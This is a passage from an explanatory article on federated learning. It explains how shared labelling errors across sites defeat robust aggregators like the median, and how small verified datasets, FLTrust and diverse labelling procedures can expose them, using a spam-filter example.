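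For example, eight sites report 50, one reports 60 and one reports 40, and either the 60 or the 40 is false. The honest mean is 51.1 if the 40 is false and 48.9 if the 60 is, so any estimate will be wrong by at least 1.1 in one of the two cases. This error arises entirely because one honest site differs from the others. Similarly, no method can fully protect Finnish mail if only one organisation receives it.

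When most sites share an error, a robust aggregator can make the result worse than plain averaging. In the earlier case, six of ten administrators import the faulty blocklist. If payslip notices reach all ten equally, the mean brings the filter's spam probability for a notice to the share of notices labelled "spam", as in the lottery example, which here is 60%. The median always follows the six, so the probability rises towards 100%.

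The mean therefore still reflects some of the disagreement between sites, and an organisation that blocks only messages with a spam probability above 90% would still receive its payslips. The median discards the four correct sites as outliers, so the filter assigns a probability near 100% to the wrong answer. If only four administrators had used the list, the median would have been better, because it would have driven the probability towards zero while the mean settled at 40%.

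### What can reveal a shared error

Comparing sites cannot reveal an error they all share, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) shows that when most of the data may be bad, a learner can still produce a short list of candidates that includes a good one, though it can no longer produce a single reliable answer. A small set of carefully checked examples can then identify the good candidate.

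Later work extends the idea. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), the checked set can be much smaller than the number of parameters, but earlier methods produced lists of candidates that were all inaccurate, so their final results were poor. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that some simple classifiers can still be learned when most of the labellers are adversarial.

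For the mail administrators, one candidate might be a filter trained by the six sites that used the blocklist, and the other a filter trained by the remaining four. The two filters disagree mainly on payslip notices. If someone checks five of these notices and has a 5% chance of mislabelling each, the chance of getting most of them wrong is about 0.1%. A random sample of mail would need about 500 messages to include five notices on average, so checking only the messages on which the filters disagree takes much less work.

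The checker should not use the blocklist, because test labels from the same list would make the faulty filter look perfect on payslip notices and make the correct one appear to have an error rate one percentage point higher. A larger test set would make this false result look more reliable.

A server can also use clean data during training. Zhang and colleagues report that 16 of the 17 defences they tested assume an honest majority. The exception, FLTrust, gives the server a small clean dataset. In each round, the server trains on this data and compares the direction of its own update with each site's. It ignores updates that point the opposite way, weights the others by how closely they match its direction, and rescales them to the length of its own update.

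When attackers manipulated their updates, FLTrust had the best average accuracy of all 17 defences, at 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.4% and 57.2% for the plain mean. Its lead was largest when sites had different data. These tests never included a majority of bad sites. FLTrust would fail against errors from the blocklist if the server had used the same list to label its own data.

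Administrators can make shared errors less likely before training starts by using different labelling procedures. If five of them use one blocklist and five use another, a sender that appears on only one list will have conflicting labels, and the filter's probability for that sender will stay near 50%. The administrators could also all label the same few hundred public or donated messages. If those with different tools disagree, at least one procedure is wrong or the guide is unclear. Agreement between administrators who use the same tool is only weak evidence that their labels are correct.

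The group can begin an audit without access to anyone's mail. Each administrator lists the guides, blocklists and software versions used to label their mail, and the group counts how many sites depend on each. If six of ten sites depend on the same blocklist, the group can train a second filter without those six and inspect the messages that the two filters treat differently. The group needs separate results for each kind of mail, because the colluding sites in the dog experiment erased a whole class while overall accuracy fell by less than four points.
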